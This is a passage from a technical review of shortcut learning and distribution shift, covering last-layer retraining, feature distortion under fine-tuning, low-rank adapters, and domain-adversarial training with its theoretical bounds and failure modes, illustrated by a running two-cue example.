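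Hill and colleagues attribute the success of methods without group labels to hidden balancing. One such method weights each held-out example by $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the original model gives the correct label and $\gamma$ is a setting. In the running example, $\hat p$ is at least 0.77 when $s$ is right and at most 0.23 when it is wrong, so the formula gives more weight to the conflicting examples. This requires the held-out data to include conflicting examples, and single-class sources, such as Fomin's prompt collections, contain none.

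The developer then needs labelled examples from elsewhere. *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) analyses how many are needed for linear models in which the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. If the domains differ in only a few dimensions, the number of target labels required grows with the number of those dimensions rather than with the size of the input. If the domains can differ arbitrarily, a few labels are generally not enough, however much source data is available. The proofs use squared error, so they don't establish how many labels a neural classifier needs.

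A feature that a probe fails to find in the last representation may still be present in an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, used out-of-distribution data to fit linear classifiers to each layer of frozen networks. In convolutional networks, the classifier on the best earlier layer outperformed the one on the last representation by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 points of worst-group accuracy on a version of CelebA. In transformers, the difference on three datasets was between $-0.2$ and $+1.3$ points. Choosing the layer also required out-of-distribution validation data, so this method, like last-layer retraining, depends on having examples that expose the problem.

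### Feature distortion

Last-layer retraining can only use the features that fine-tuning leaves, and fine-tuning can damage good features even when the training data contains no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens. A new classifier's final layer usually starts out random, and while it is still wrong, its errors also change the pretrained features, but only for the kinds of input that occur in training.

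They analyse a network with two linear layers, $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$, where $B$ turns the input into $k$ features and $v$ is the final layer. For squared error, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B\,(v\cdot Bx - y)^2 = 2\,(v\cdot Bx - y)\,v\,x^\top$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and no update changes $Bu$, the features for inputs along $u$. Features along the training directions do change, and the final layer adjusts to them, so it no longer fits the unchanged features.

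We can solve a case with two input coordinates exactly. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, pretraining has already produced the single feature $x_1 + x_2$, and every fine-tuning input has $x_2 = 0$.

1. Linear probing freezes the feature and trains only the final weight $v$. It finds $v = 1$, which is correct for every input.
2. Fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and also trains the feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, in which both coefficients start at 1. Because $x_2$ is always zero, $b_2$ never moves.
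3. As $v$ grows, so does $b_1$. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, with $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$.
4. The fitted rule is $x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$. It makes no errors in the training domain and underestimates the effect of $x_2$ by 21%.

Early stopping would not help here, because $v$ rises from 0 to 0.79 without ever reaching 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for every moment in training:

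$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the out-of-distribution error, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the target inputs vary in their least variable direction, and $w_\star$ is the true rule. The cosine measures how far the pretrained features $R_0$ extend into $S^\perp$, the directions missing from the training data. The distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones is at most $\epsilon$. The mismatch between the final layer at initialization, $v_0$, and the best final layer, $v_\star$, is $\varphi^2 = |(v_0\cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star\cdot v_\star)^2|$.

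The bound guarantees an error only when the pretrained features are good and the initial final layer is poor. As the features approach the ideal, linear probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. In distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error because, unlike linear probing, it can correct flaws in the features.

### Training the final layer first

As a remedy, the theory suggests training the final layer alone, then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the two-coordinate case, fine-tuning would start at $v = 1$ with no training error, so no parameters would change. Kumar and colleagues compared this two-stage method with the two simpler ones on ten tests of distribution shift. These included training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings, and training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and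 Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The two exceptions were test sets that other researchers had built to resemble the original data closely. Pretraining quality also mattered. With a weaker pretrained network on an animal classification task, fine-tuning scored 71% out of distribution, compared with 66% for linear probing.

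They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on that task. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, and it seems unlikely to explain a seven-point gap in average accuracy by itself. Training the final layer first cut both distances to about 0.001 and improved accuracy, which is more persuasive evidence. Even choosing the stopping point and learning rate with out-of-distribution test data left fine-tuning at 61.3%, below linear probing at 67.1%.

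This recipe protects features from distortion, but it doesn't remove a shortcut. If the frozen representation contains both cues, a final layer trained on data from A already relies on $s$, and the second stage starts from that layer.

### What comes from pretraining

In a frozen network, a shortcut can be as easy for a classifier to use as the core feature. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested image classifiers on objects that appear without their usual surroundings. With a linear probe on frozen DINOv3, the gap between typical and atypical scenes was 23.9 points, compared with 21.5 for DINOv2 and 19.3 for the original DINO, so the gap did not shrink with newer pretraining. Changing only the final layer's training data reduced the DINOv3 gap to 6.0 points. DINOv3 therefore already had the features for recognising the objects, but ordinary training of the final layer underused them.

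The choice of pretraining task can make a shortcut less available. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to diagnose heart failure from data in which every patient with the condition was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. A fully fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.66 (95% CI 0.54 to 0.77) on patients for whom age did not predict the diagnosis. They then trained a second network on large public X-ray collections and on pneumonia cases without the age skew, froze it, and fitted only the final layer to the skewed heart-failure data. Its AUROC was 0.84 (95% CI 0.73 to 0.92). Performance generally fell as they unfroze more of the network. This procedure reverses last-layer retraining, which fits the final layer to balanced data after the rest of the network has been trained on skewed data. The test set had only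 111 patients, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, added symbols to chest X-rays so that the symbol usually revealed the diagnosis. They trained one network to predict the diagnoses directly and another to match each X-ray with its written report. They then trained both networks further on a small set of X-rays without symbols. On test images where the symbols pointed to the wrong answer, the directly trained network had an AUROC of 0.012, meaning it almost always ranked patients without a diagnosis above patients who had it. The network trained to match reports had an AUROC of 0.648.

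The persistence of the shortcut fits the linear argument, since training on images without symbols produces little gradient that would change the response to symbols. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the directly trained network kept its old final layer, while the other received a new one that had never been trained on symbols. This may account for some of the difference. Training on reports also lowered performance on ordinary X-rays. When neither network had been exposed to symbols, the one trained on reports scored 0.812, against 0.867 for the one trained directly.

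### Full fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and frozen networks

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between freezing a network and fine-tuning all of it. They freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and train a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. (This $B$ is unrelated to the feature matrix above.) For a 384 by 384 weight matrix and a rank-8 correction, this means training 6,144 numbers instead of 147,456.

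The ranking of the three approaches varies across recent results. Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest reversal in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler*. They adapted DINOv3 to recognise human activities from radar. After training each network on the source domain, they froze it and fitted a new final layer with ten labelled target examples per class. The scores therefore reflect the information available in the representation, not how the old final layer used it.

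| Change between domains | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | Frozen network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older people | 82.1% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| Different direction of movement | 81.4% | 83.6% | 38.2% |
| Different dataset and radar | 30.9% | 66.9% | 63.9% |

Always guessing the most common activity in the new dataset would score 29.4%. After full fine-tuning, a new final layer trained on so few examples could recover almost no useful features, although the pretrained network had contained many more. For the new direction of movement, however, the frozen network lacked usable features, and training on the source domain supplied them. Full fine-tuning had the highest in-distribution accuracy, so that measure did not reveal the loss of features.

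Fine-tuning had different effects in two studies of forged images. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), fine-tuning on 720,000 real and generated images barely changed accuracy on images from other generators, which stayed between 74.5% and 75.1%, compared with 75.0% for the frozen network. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports that the two smaller networks collapsed under full fine-tuning on 5,123 images, with average F1 scores of 0.221 and 0.110. Their training was unstable, so this failure is stronger evidence about optimisation on little data than about shortcuts.

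In contrast, *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning consistently beat adapters when only a few examples of a new task were available. Full fine-tuning also changed the weights less, typically by 0.01 to 0.07, against 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA, so training fewer parameters does not guarantee a smaller change to the network. The few-shot and radar results are compatible because learning a task from a few of its own examples is different from training on one domain and moving to another. *Beyond LoRA* (2026), which compared 11 methods on 10 pretrained models, also found that the value of full fine-tuning depended on the model and the dataset.

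Limiting an adapter's rank does little to prevent shortcut reliance. In *FiLoRA* (2026), models adapted by full fine-tuning, LoRA or prompting alone all changed many of their predictions when researchers removed the spurious feature. One possible reason, hypothesized in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product* (2025), is that an adapter with few directions available may use them for the features that dominate the training data. Sun and Troitskii's result seems to conflict with this, since removing the smaller components of a weight change reduced shortcut reliance. However, they removed those components after training, whereas LoRA limits the rank during training.

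Another approach uses the pretrained model as a reference point. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds unintended factors in the weights of an ordinary LoRA run, then blocks new reliance on them in a second run. It leaves the pretrained features behind these factors in place because the model may need them for the task. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat what the pretrained and fine-tuned representations share as the stable part. That assumption is risky when the pretrained network already encodes the shortcut, because both representations then share it. DINOv3, for example, already encodes an object's usual surroundings.

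## How domain-adversarial training works, and how its optimization fails

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) changes the representation using unlabelled examples from the target domain, where the classifier will be used. The reasoning is that if the representation contains no information about the domain, a final layer that works in the source domain should also work in the target. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the method and stated that, under covariate shift, invariant features would make accuracy equal in both domains. Equal accuracy also requires the representation to have the same relation to the label in both domains, which nobody can check with unlabelled target examples.

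### Three networks and one training step

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the full method. A feature extractor with parameters $\theta$ computes a vector representation of the input. A label classifier with parameters $w$ uses this vector to predict the class, and a domain classifier with parameters $\phi$ uses it to predict whether the input came from the source or target domain.

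Only the source examples need class labels. The domain labels are free, because the developer knows which dataset each example came from. In the image experiments, half of each batch of 128 consisted of labelled source images and half of unlabelled target images. The objective combines the cross-entropy losses of the two classifiers:

$$E(\theta,w,\phi)=L_{\text{label}}(\theta,w)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(\theta,\phi)$$

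The goal of training is a saddle point, where $\theta$ and $w$ minimise $E$ while $\phi$ maximises it. Because of the minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\phi$ trains $\phi$ to predict the domain as well as possible. Minimising $E$ over $\theta$ makes the domain harder to predict while keeping the class predictable, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Gradient reversal makes this possible with an ordinary optimiser. A layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. One training step with learning rate $\mu$ looks like this:

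```
h_A = features(x_A; θ)        # labelled source inputs
h_B = features(x_B; θ)        # unlabelled target inputs

L_label  = mean cross_entropy(label_classifier(h_A; w), y_A)
L_domain = mean cross_entropy(domain_classifier(h_A; φ), source)
         + mean cross_entropy(domain_classifier(h_B; φ), target)

g_w = gradient of L_label  with respect to w
g_φ = gradient of L_domain with respect to φ
g_θ = gradient of L_label  with respect to θ
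      − λ × gradient of L_domain with respect to θ

w ← w − μ g_w
φ ← φ − μ g_φ
θ ← θ − μ g_θ
```

With a plus sign in the formula for `g_θ`, the network would learn features that make the domains easier to separate. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and uses the other two parts.

Early in training the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually in their image experiments:

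$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The schedule applied only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trained at full weight throughout, so that it learned as fast as the label classifier. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, and they called their choice of domain classifier arbitrary. The domain classifier had two hidden layers of 1,024 units for most of the image tasks.

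"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" first demonstrated the method on points forming two interleaved crescents, one per class, with the target domain rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) classified all points in both domains correctly. Each class kept its shape under the rotation, so matching the two domains also matched the classes.

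### The bound that motivates it

The theoretical case for DANN comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of two-class classifiers that training can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_A(f)$ and $\varepsilon_B(f)$ be the error rates of a classifier $f$ in the source and target. Then

$$\varepsilon_B(f)\;\le\;\varepsilon_A(f)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(A,B)+\beta$$

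The divergence $\Delta(A,B)$, which most papers write as $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures how separable the domains are. It is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers from $\mathcal H$ disagree. The joint error $\beta$ is the lowest value of $\varepsilon_A(f')+\varepsilon_B(f')$ that any single classifier $f'$ in $\mathcal H$ can reach. The proof takes three steps, with $f^*$ as that best joint classifier:

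1. If $f$ is wrong on a target example, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_B(f)\le\varepsilon_B(f^*)+P_B(f\ne f^*)$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, $P_B(f\ne f^*)\le P_A(f\ne f^*)+\tfrac12\Delta(A,B)$.
3. If the two disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong. So $P_A(f\ne f^*)\le\varepsilon_A(f)+\varepsilon_A(f^*)$.

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound.

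In the running example, suppose $\mathcal H$ contains every rule based on the two cues. The cues agree on 81.5% of examples in A and 50% in B, so half the divergence is 0.315. The best joint classifier follows $c$ and has a 15% error rate in each domain, so $\beta$ is 0.30. For the rule that follows $s$, the bound is $0.05+0.315+0.30=0.665$, and the actual target error is 0.50. For the rule that follows $c$, the bound is 0.765 and the actual target error is 0.15. The bound holds for both rules but is lower for the worse one, because source error is the only term that differs.

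To estimate the divergence in practice, the developer trains a classifier to tell the domains apart and measures its error $\epsilon$ on fresh examples, half from each domain. The estimate, called the proxy $\mathcal A$-distance, is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 at chance and 2 when the domains are perfectly separable. In the running example, the best possible domain classifier is right 65.75% of the time, which gives 0.63, the exact divergence. DANN uses this estimate as a training signal, since features that raise the domain classifier's error lower it.

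Training therefore reduces the source error and the estimated divergence, but not $\beta$, which depends on target labels the developer doesn't have. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021) point out in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* that $\beta$ may be small for the original inputs and still grow during training, because the feature extractor can discard information that the best joint classifier needed. This risk is greater under label shift.

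A small divergence isn't necessary for good transfer either. Ganin and colleagues discuss an earlier method that learned features by reconstructing corrupted product reviews. These features improved accuracy on new kinds of product even though the proxy distance between domains was larger with them than with the raw text.

### Other definitions of invariance

DANN performs marginal alignment, meaning that it matches the overall distribution of the representation and ignores the classes. *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the danger that one class in the source will line up with a different class in the target. One response is to train a separate domain classifier for each class. Other methods replace the domain classifier with a direct penalty, which the developer multiplies by $\lambda$ and adds to the label loss:

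| Method | Penalty | What it makes equal across domains | Class labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional alignment | $-\sum_k L_{\text{domain}}^{(k)}$ | The representation within each class $k$ | Source, plus predicted labels for the target |
| CORAL | $\frac{1}{4m^2}\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert_F^2$ | The covariance of the representation | Source only |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | $\sum_d\lVert\nabla_v R_d(v f)\rVert^2$ at $v=1$ | The best final layer for the representation | Every training domain |
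| V-REx | $\mathrm{Var}_d(R_d)$ | The average loss | Every training domain |

In these formulas, $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the covariance matrices of the $m$ entries of the representation, $R_d$ is the average label loss in domain $d$, and $f$ is the network's raw output. The IRM row shows the form usually used in practice, where $v$ is a dummy multiplier. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the loss in any domain.

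With labelled data from both A and B, V-REx can penalize reliance on a shortcut. In the running example, the penalty is 0 for a model that uses $c$ alone, whose loss is 0.42 in each domain, and 0.44 for a model that uses $s$ alone, whose losses are 0.20 and 1.52. Marginal alignment cannot compare losses across domains without target labels, and a shortcut can survive even perfect alignment if its values are equally common in both domains.

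### Known targets and unseen domains

In domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled inputs from the target domain, whereas domain generalization provides several labelled source domains and no data from the target, which may not exist yet. Researchers have applied DANN to domain generalization by training the domain classifier to predict which source domain an example came from.

Sicilia and colleagues argue that the original bound doesn't justify this use, because it contains the divergence between source and target, whereas the algorithm reduces the divergence between pairs of sources. Extending earlier work, they prove a bound for sources $P_1,\dots,P_k$ and an unseen target $T$:

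$$\varepsilon_T(f)\le\sum_i a_i\,\varepsilon_i(f)+\tfrac12\min_{S}\Delta(S,T)+\tfrac12\max_{i,j}\Delta(P_i,P_j)+\sum_i a_i\,\beta_i$$

The weights $a_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $\beta_i$ is the joint error for source $i$ and the target. The minimum is over $S$, a set of distributions around the sources that includes every mixture of them.

Aligning the sources lowers the largest divergence between them, but it can also shrink the set of distributions around them. The target may then be further from the nearest member of that set, so the bound's second term grows while its third falls. As a result, the bound for an unseen domain could be no lower than before, even with the domain classifier at chance and every joint error still small. Sicilia and colleagues respond by adding a step that keeps the sources diverse during training.

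### A domain classifier that is too weak

When half the examples come from each domain, 50% accuracy from the domain classifier can mean either that the representation contains no information about the domain, as intended, or that this classifier can't use the information.

A weak domain classifier can fail completely in the running example. Suppose the representation is the pair $(c,s)$ and the domain classifier is a logistic regression, as in Ganin and colleagues' smallest network. Each cue is $+1$ half the time in both domains, so the average representation is the same in A and B. The logistic regression's best weights are therefore zero, and it gives every example a 50% chance of coming from either domain. With zero weights, the reversed gradient is also zero, so it doesn't change the features.

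A domain classifier with a hidden layer could reach 65.75% accuracy by testing whether the two cues agree. CORAL would also detect the difference between the domains, because the covariance between the cues is 0.63 in A and 0 in B.

Ganin and colleagues state that the theory requires a domain classifier that can represent every rule the label classifier can. The bound above requires more, because the domain classifier must also be able to pick out the examples on which any two label classifiers disagree. For example, "follow $c$" and "follow $s$" are both linear rules, but they disagree exactly when $c\ne s$, and no linear rule can pick out those examples.

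### Recovering the attribute with a fresh classifier

A stricter check is to freeze the representation after training and fit a new classifier to it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this for networks trained on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. During training, gradient reversal was supposed to hide the tweet author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and wording. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

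During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%. In the sentiment experiment, it was 49.0% after 50 epochs, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. A new classifier reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The divergence, measured by the proxy distance, is about zero when calculated from the adversary's accuracy and 0.39 when calculated from the 59.7% accuracy.

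| Task and hidden attribute | Recovery without adversary | Recovery after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed 59% of the above-chance recovery in the first row but only 16% in the third. Overfitting doesn't explain the remaining recovery. When Elazar and Goldberg fitted new classifiers to 90% of the adversary's training data and tested them on the other 10%, recovery was between 58.1% and 64.3%.

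A likelier reason is that the adversary has to train on a representation that keeps changing. The feature extractor can lower the adversary's accuracy without removing domain information, by encoding it in a way the current adversary doesn't use. A new classifier can train to convergence on fixed features.

They also built a version of the sentiment data in which race predicted sentiment, so that race could serve as a shortcut. A new classifier recovered race from the ordinary network with 73.5% accuracy, and with 60.6% accuracy after adversarial training. When the adversary had 500 to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, this accuracy was higher, between 63.8% and 69.4%, so the adversary's limited capacity was not the main obstacle here.

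Paul, Ferrari and colleagues met the same problem in a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity (*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, 2026). To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the feature extractor. A logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered sex, tissue, measurement platform and dataset identity above chance. Recovery mostly fell as they raised the adversarial weight from 0 to 50, but not steadily. They suggest limited adversary capacity and correlation between the attributes and age as possible causes. If the attributes correlate with age, the network can't predict age well without keeping some information about them.

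Other methods for learning invariant features also leave domain information in those features. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained networks with 22 algorithms and fitted linear probes to them, which predicted the domain above chance in most tests. On images of rotated digits, where chance was 20%, a probe on the last layer scored 55% after class-conditional adversarial training and 26% after CORAL, yet the two networks had 97% and 98% accuracy on unseen rotations. Residual domain information therefore doesn't show that the classifier relies on a shortcut, though it is evidence that alignment failed.

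When some values of the attribute are more common than others, the right baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, not 50%. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* (Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate adversary for each of age, sex and ethnicity, and counts an attribute as protected only if a new classifier can't beat this baseline.

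### Gradients of the wrong size

Gradient reversal gives the domain classifier and the feature extractor the same gradient with opposite signs, although they need large updates on different examples. Let $q$ be the probability that the domain classifier assigns to an example's true domain. The slope of the domain loss with respect to the classifier's raw score has size $1-q$, so confident correct predictions produce little gradient, as in gradient starvation. The feature extractor most needs to change the features of examples whose domain is obvious, but an example with $q=0.99$ gives it a signal 50 times weaker than an example with $q=0.5$, whose domain the classifier cannot tell.

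*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes how this can stall training, because the domain classifier converges early and the gradient for the features vanishes. One alternative trains the feature extractor with the domain labels swapped, which makes its loss $-\ln(1-q)$. Another, the domain confusion loss, compares the predicted domain probabilities with an even split.

| Loss for the feature extractor | Slope | At $q=0.99$ | At $q=0.5$ |
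|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient reversal | $1-q$ | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Swapped labels | $q$ | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Domain confusion | $\lvert q-0.5\rvert$ | 0.49 | 0 |

Swapped labels give a strong signal where it is needed, but they can cause oscillation when the features of both domains can change. Even at the optimum, where the domains match, their loss has a slope of 0.5, while the confusion loss has a slope of zero. With swapped labels, the domain classifier can then respond to any movement in the features by reversing its predictions.

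Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, make the same criticism of gradient reversal. They wanted a language model to stop using dangerous knowledge, and trained a classifier to recognise requests for it from the model's representation. Gradient reversal worked less well for them than alternating between phases, in which they trained the classifier to convergence, froze it, changed the representation, and repeated the cycle. They give no figures for this comparison, and their task differs from adapting a classifier to a new domain.

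Gradients of a suitable size do not guarantee convergence. Suppose that near the saddle point the objective is simply $E=\theta\phi$, with one number for each player. Updating both at once gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\phi,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+\mu\theta$$

and the squared distance from the saddle point, $\theta^2+\phi^2$, grows by a factor of $1+\mu^2$ at every step. With $\mu=0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Real objectives usually contain other terms that can damp this motion, but the example shows that a saddle point may exist without gradient descent reaching it.

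### Variation between runs and settings

In the sentiment experiment, raising the adversarial weight did not reliably remove more information about race. Elazar and Goldberg could still recover race 56.0% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 60.2% with $\lambda=3$. At $\lambda=5$, the network predicted sentiment only at chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced recovery to 54.8%, but task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs. With ten adversaries, the network never learned the task.

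Which information remains also depends on the random seed. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the default experiment with ten seeds and trained a new classifier after each. At least nine of the ten classifiers agreed on only 946 of about 10,000 tweets. Independent guesses would have agreed on about 215, so some of the leakage was consistent across runs, but most was not. The shared answer was right for 82% of the 946 tweets. An average recovery rate close to chance can therefore hide a small group of examples whose attribute is still easy to predict.

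Fixed settings can also suit one pair of domains and fail on another. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024) tested a variant that freezes the source network and trains a separate feature extractor for the target. It used the same settings for all six transfers among three collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose by 25.8 points in the best case and fell by 0.3 in the worst.

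After one adaptation from house numbers to handwritten digits, accuracy on house numbers dropped from 86.9% to 36.6%. That drop is for the new feature extractor, and a developer who knows each input's domain can still use the original network for house numbers. Choi and colleagues first used a domain classifier with 100 units in each hidden layer, but it performed poorly, so they replaced it with one that had 500 units per layer.

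Published results can be hard to reproduce for the same reason. When Zhu and colleagues ran the 22 algorithms with default settings, their results for DANN, its class-conditional version and IRM on one image benchmark differed from the published ones by at least three standard deviations. Paul and colleagues found early training so unstable that they allowed early stopping only after 50 epochs.

### Choosing λ without target labels

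The best weight varies widely between tasks. Ganin and colleagues used $\lambda=6$ for the rotated crescents and a schedule rising to 1 for images, while their selection procedure most often chose about 0.31 for product reviews. A developer with labelled target examples could compare these values directly, but DANN is meant for cases without them.

Accuracy on source data is a poor substitute because it can be higher for a model that relies on the shortcut. The domain classifier's accuracy is also a poor guide because it can be at chance while domain information remains, as happened with the tweets.

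Ganin and colleagues proposed a procedure called reverse validation for their smaller experiments:

1. Train a classifier with a given $\lambda$, using labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
2. Use it to assign labels to the target data.
3. Train a second classifier in the opposite direction, treating the newly labelled target data as the source and the original source as the unlabelled target.
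4. Measure the second classifier's accuracy on held-out source examples, whose true labels are known, and choose the $\lambda$ with the highest score.

With all settings chosen this way, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy over twelve transfers from one kind of product review to another, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network. DANN scored higher on nine of the twelve. This small gain is weak evidence that the selection procedure works.

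Reverse validation can also select a classifier that follows the shortcut. Suppose one value of $\lambda$ produces a classifier that follows $s$ and another produces one that follows $c$. The $s$ classifier labels every example in B according to $s$, so the second classifier, which is trained on those labels, also learns to follow $s$ and scores 95% in A. When the $c$ classifier provides the labels, the score is 85%. The procedure therefore selects the $s$ classifier, although its accuracy in B is at chance.

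No refinement of the procedure can solve this in general. In another target domain, B′, $s$ might match the label 85% of the time and $c$ only 50%. In both B and B′, all four combinations of the two cues are equally common, so unlabelled data from the two domains looks identical. Any method that uses only labelled data from A and unlabelled target data must therefore produce the same classifier for both. A classifier that follows $c$ is 85% accurate in B and 50% accurate in B′, and the figures are reversed for one that follows $s$.

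## Shortcuts that pass the domain-invariance test

A shortcut can survive even when domain-adversarial training succeeds completely, so that no domain classifier, however powerful, can predict an example's domain from the representation. In the running example, perfect alignment removes the core cue and leaves the classifier with only the shortcut.

### The running example under perfect alignment

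The two cues reveal the domain only in combination, since they agree 81.5% of the time in A and 50% in B. An invariant representation therefore cannot contain both.

Only three representations of the pair $(c,s)$ are invariant. The pair takes four values. In A, the two values on which the cues agree have probability 0.4075 each and the other two have 0.0925 each, while in B all four have probability 0.25. A network can discard information by merging some of these values, but the result is invariant only if each resulting set contains as many agreeing values as disagreeing ones. The network can therefore keep only $c$, keep only $s$, or merge all four values and keep nothing.

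The table compares these options with keeping both cues. The domain loss is the best possible domain classifier's loss, summed over the two domains, and its maximum is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The last column gives accuracy in B after refitting the final layer on labelled data from B.

| Representation | Label loss in A | Domain loss | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in B, refitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
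| Both cues | 0.14 | 1.27 | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| $s$ only | 0.20 | 1.39 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| $c$ only | 0.42 | 1.39 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Neither | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training minimises the label loss minus $\lambda$ times the domain loss. The last three representations have the same domain loss, so the best of them is $s$ alone, which has the lowest label loss. Keeping both cues is better than keeping $s$ alone only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.5, because it lowers the label loss by 0.056 but adds a domain penalty of $0.113\lambda$. In both cases the classifier follows $s$ and scores 50% in B, and no value of $\lambda$ makes $c$ alone the best choice.

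The first two rows have the same accuracies, but refitting the final layer can repair only the first classifier. After perfect alignment, the representation contains only $s$, which is unrelated to the label in B, so no final layer can beat chance.

The bound from Ben-David and colleagues is lower for the core cue $c$ than for the shortcut $s$, but only because it includes the joint error $\beta$, which the training objective leaves out. With $s$ alone, the source error is 0.05 and the divergence is zero, but $\beta$ is 0.55, because the best rule based on $s$ is wrong on 5% of examples in A and 50% in B. With $c$ alone, the source error is 0.15 and $\beta$ is 0.30. The full bound is therefore 0.60 for $s$ and 0.45 for $c$, while without $\beta$ the totals are 0.05 and 0.15.

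Accuracy in the target domain can even fall below chance. If $s$ matched the label only 5% of the time there, it would still be $+1$ half the time and would still pass the test, but the aligned classifier would be only 5% accurate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call such a cue a label-flipping feature because its correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two domains. They prove that exact marginal alignment can select such a feature even when all classes are equally common in both domains. In their construction, the representation of each source class has the same distribution as that of a target class, but at least some source classes are matched to the wrong target class.

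### Aligning each class separately

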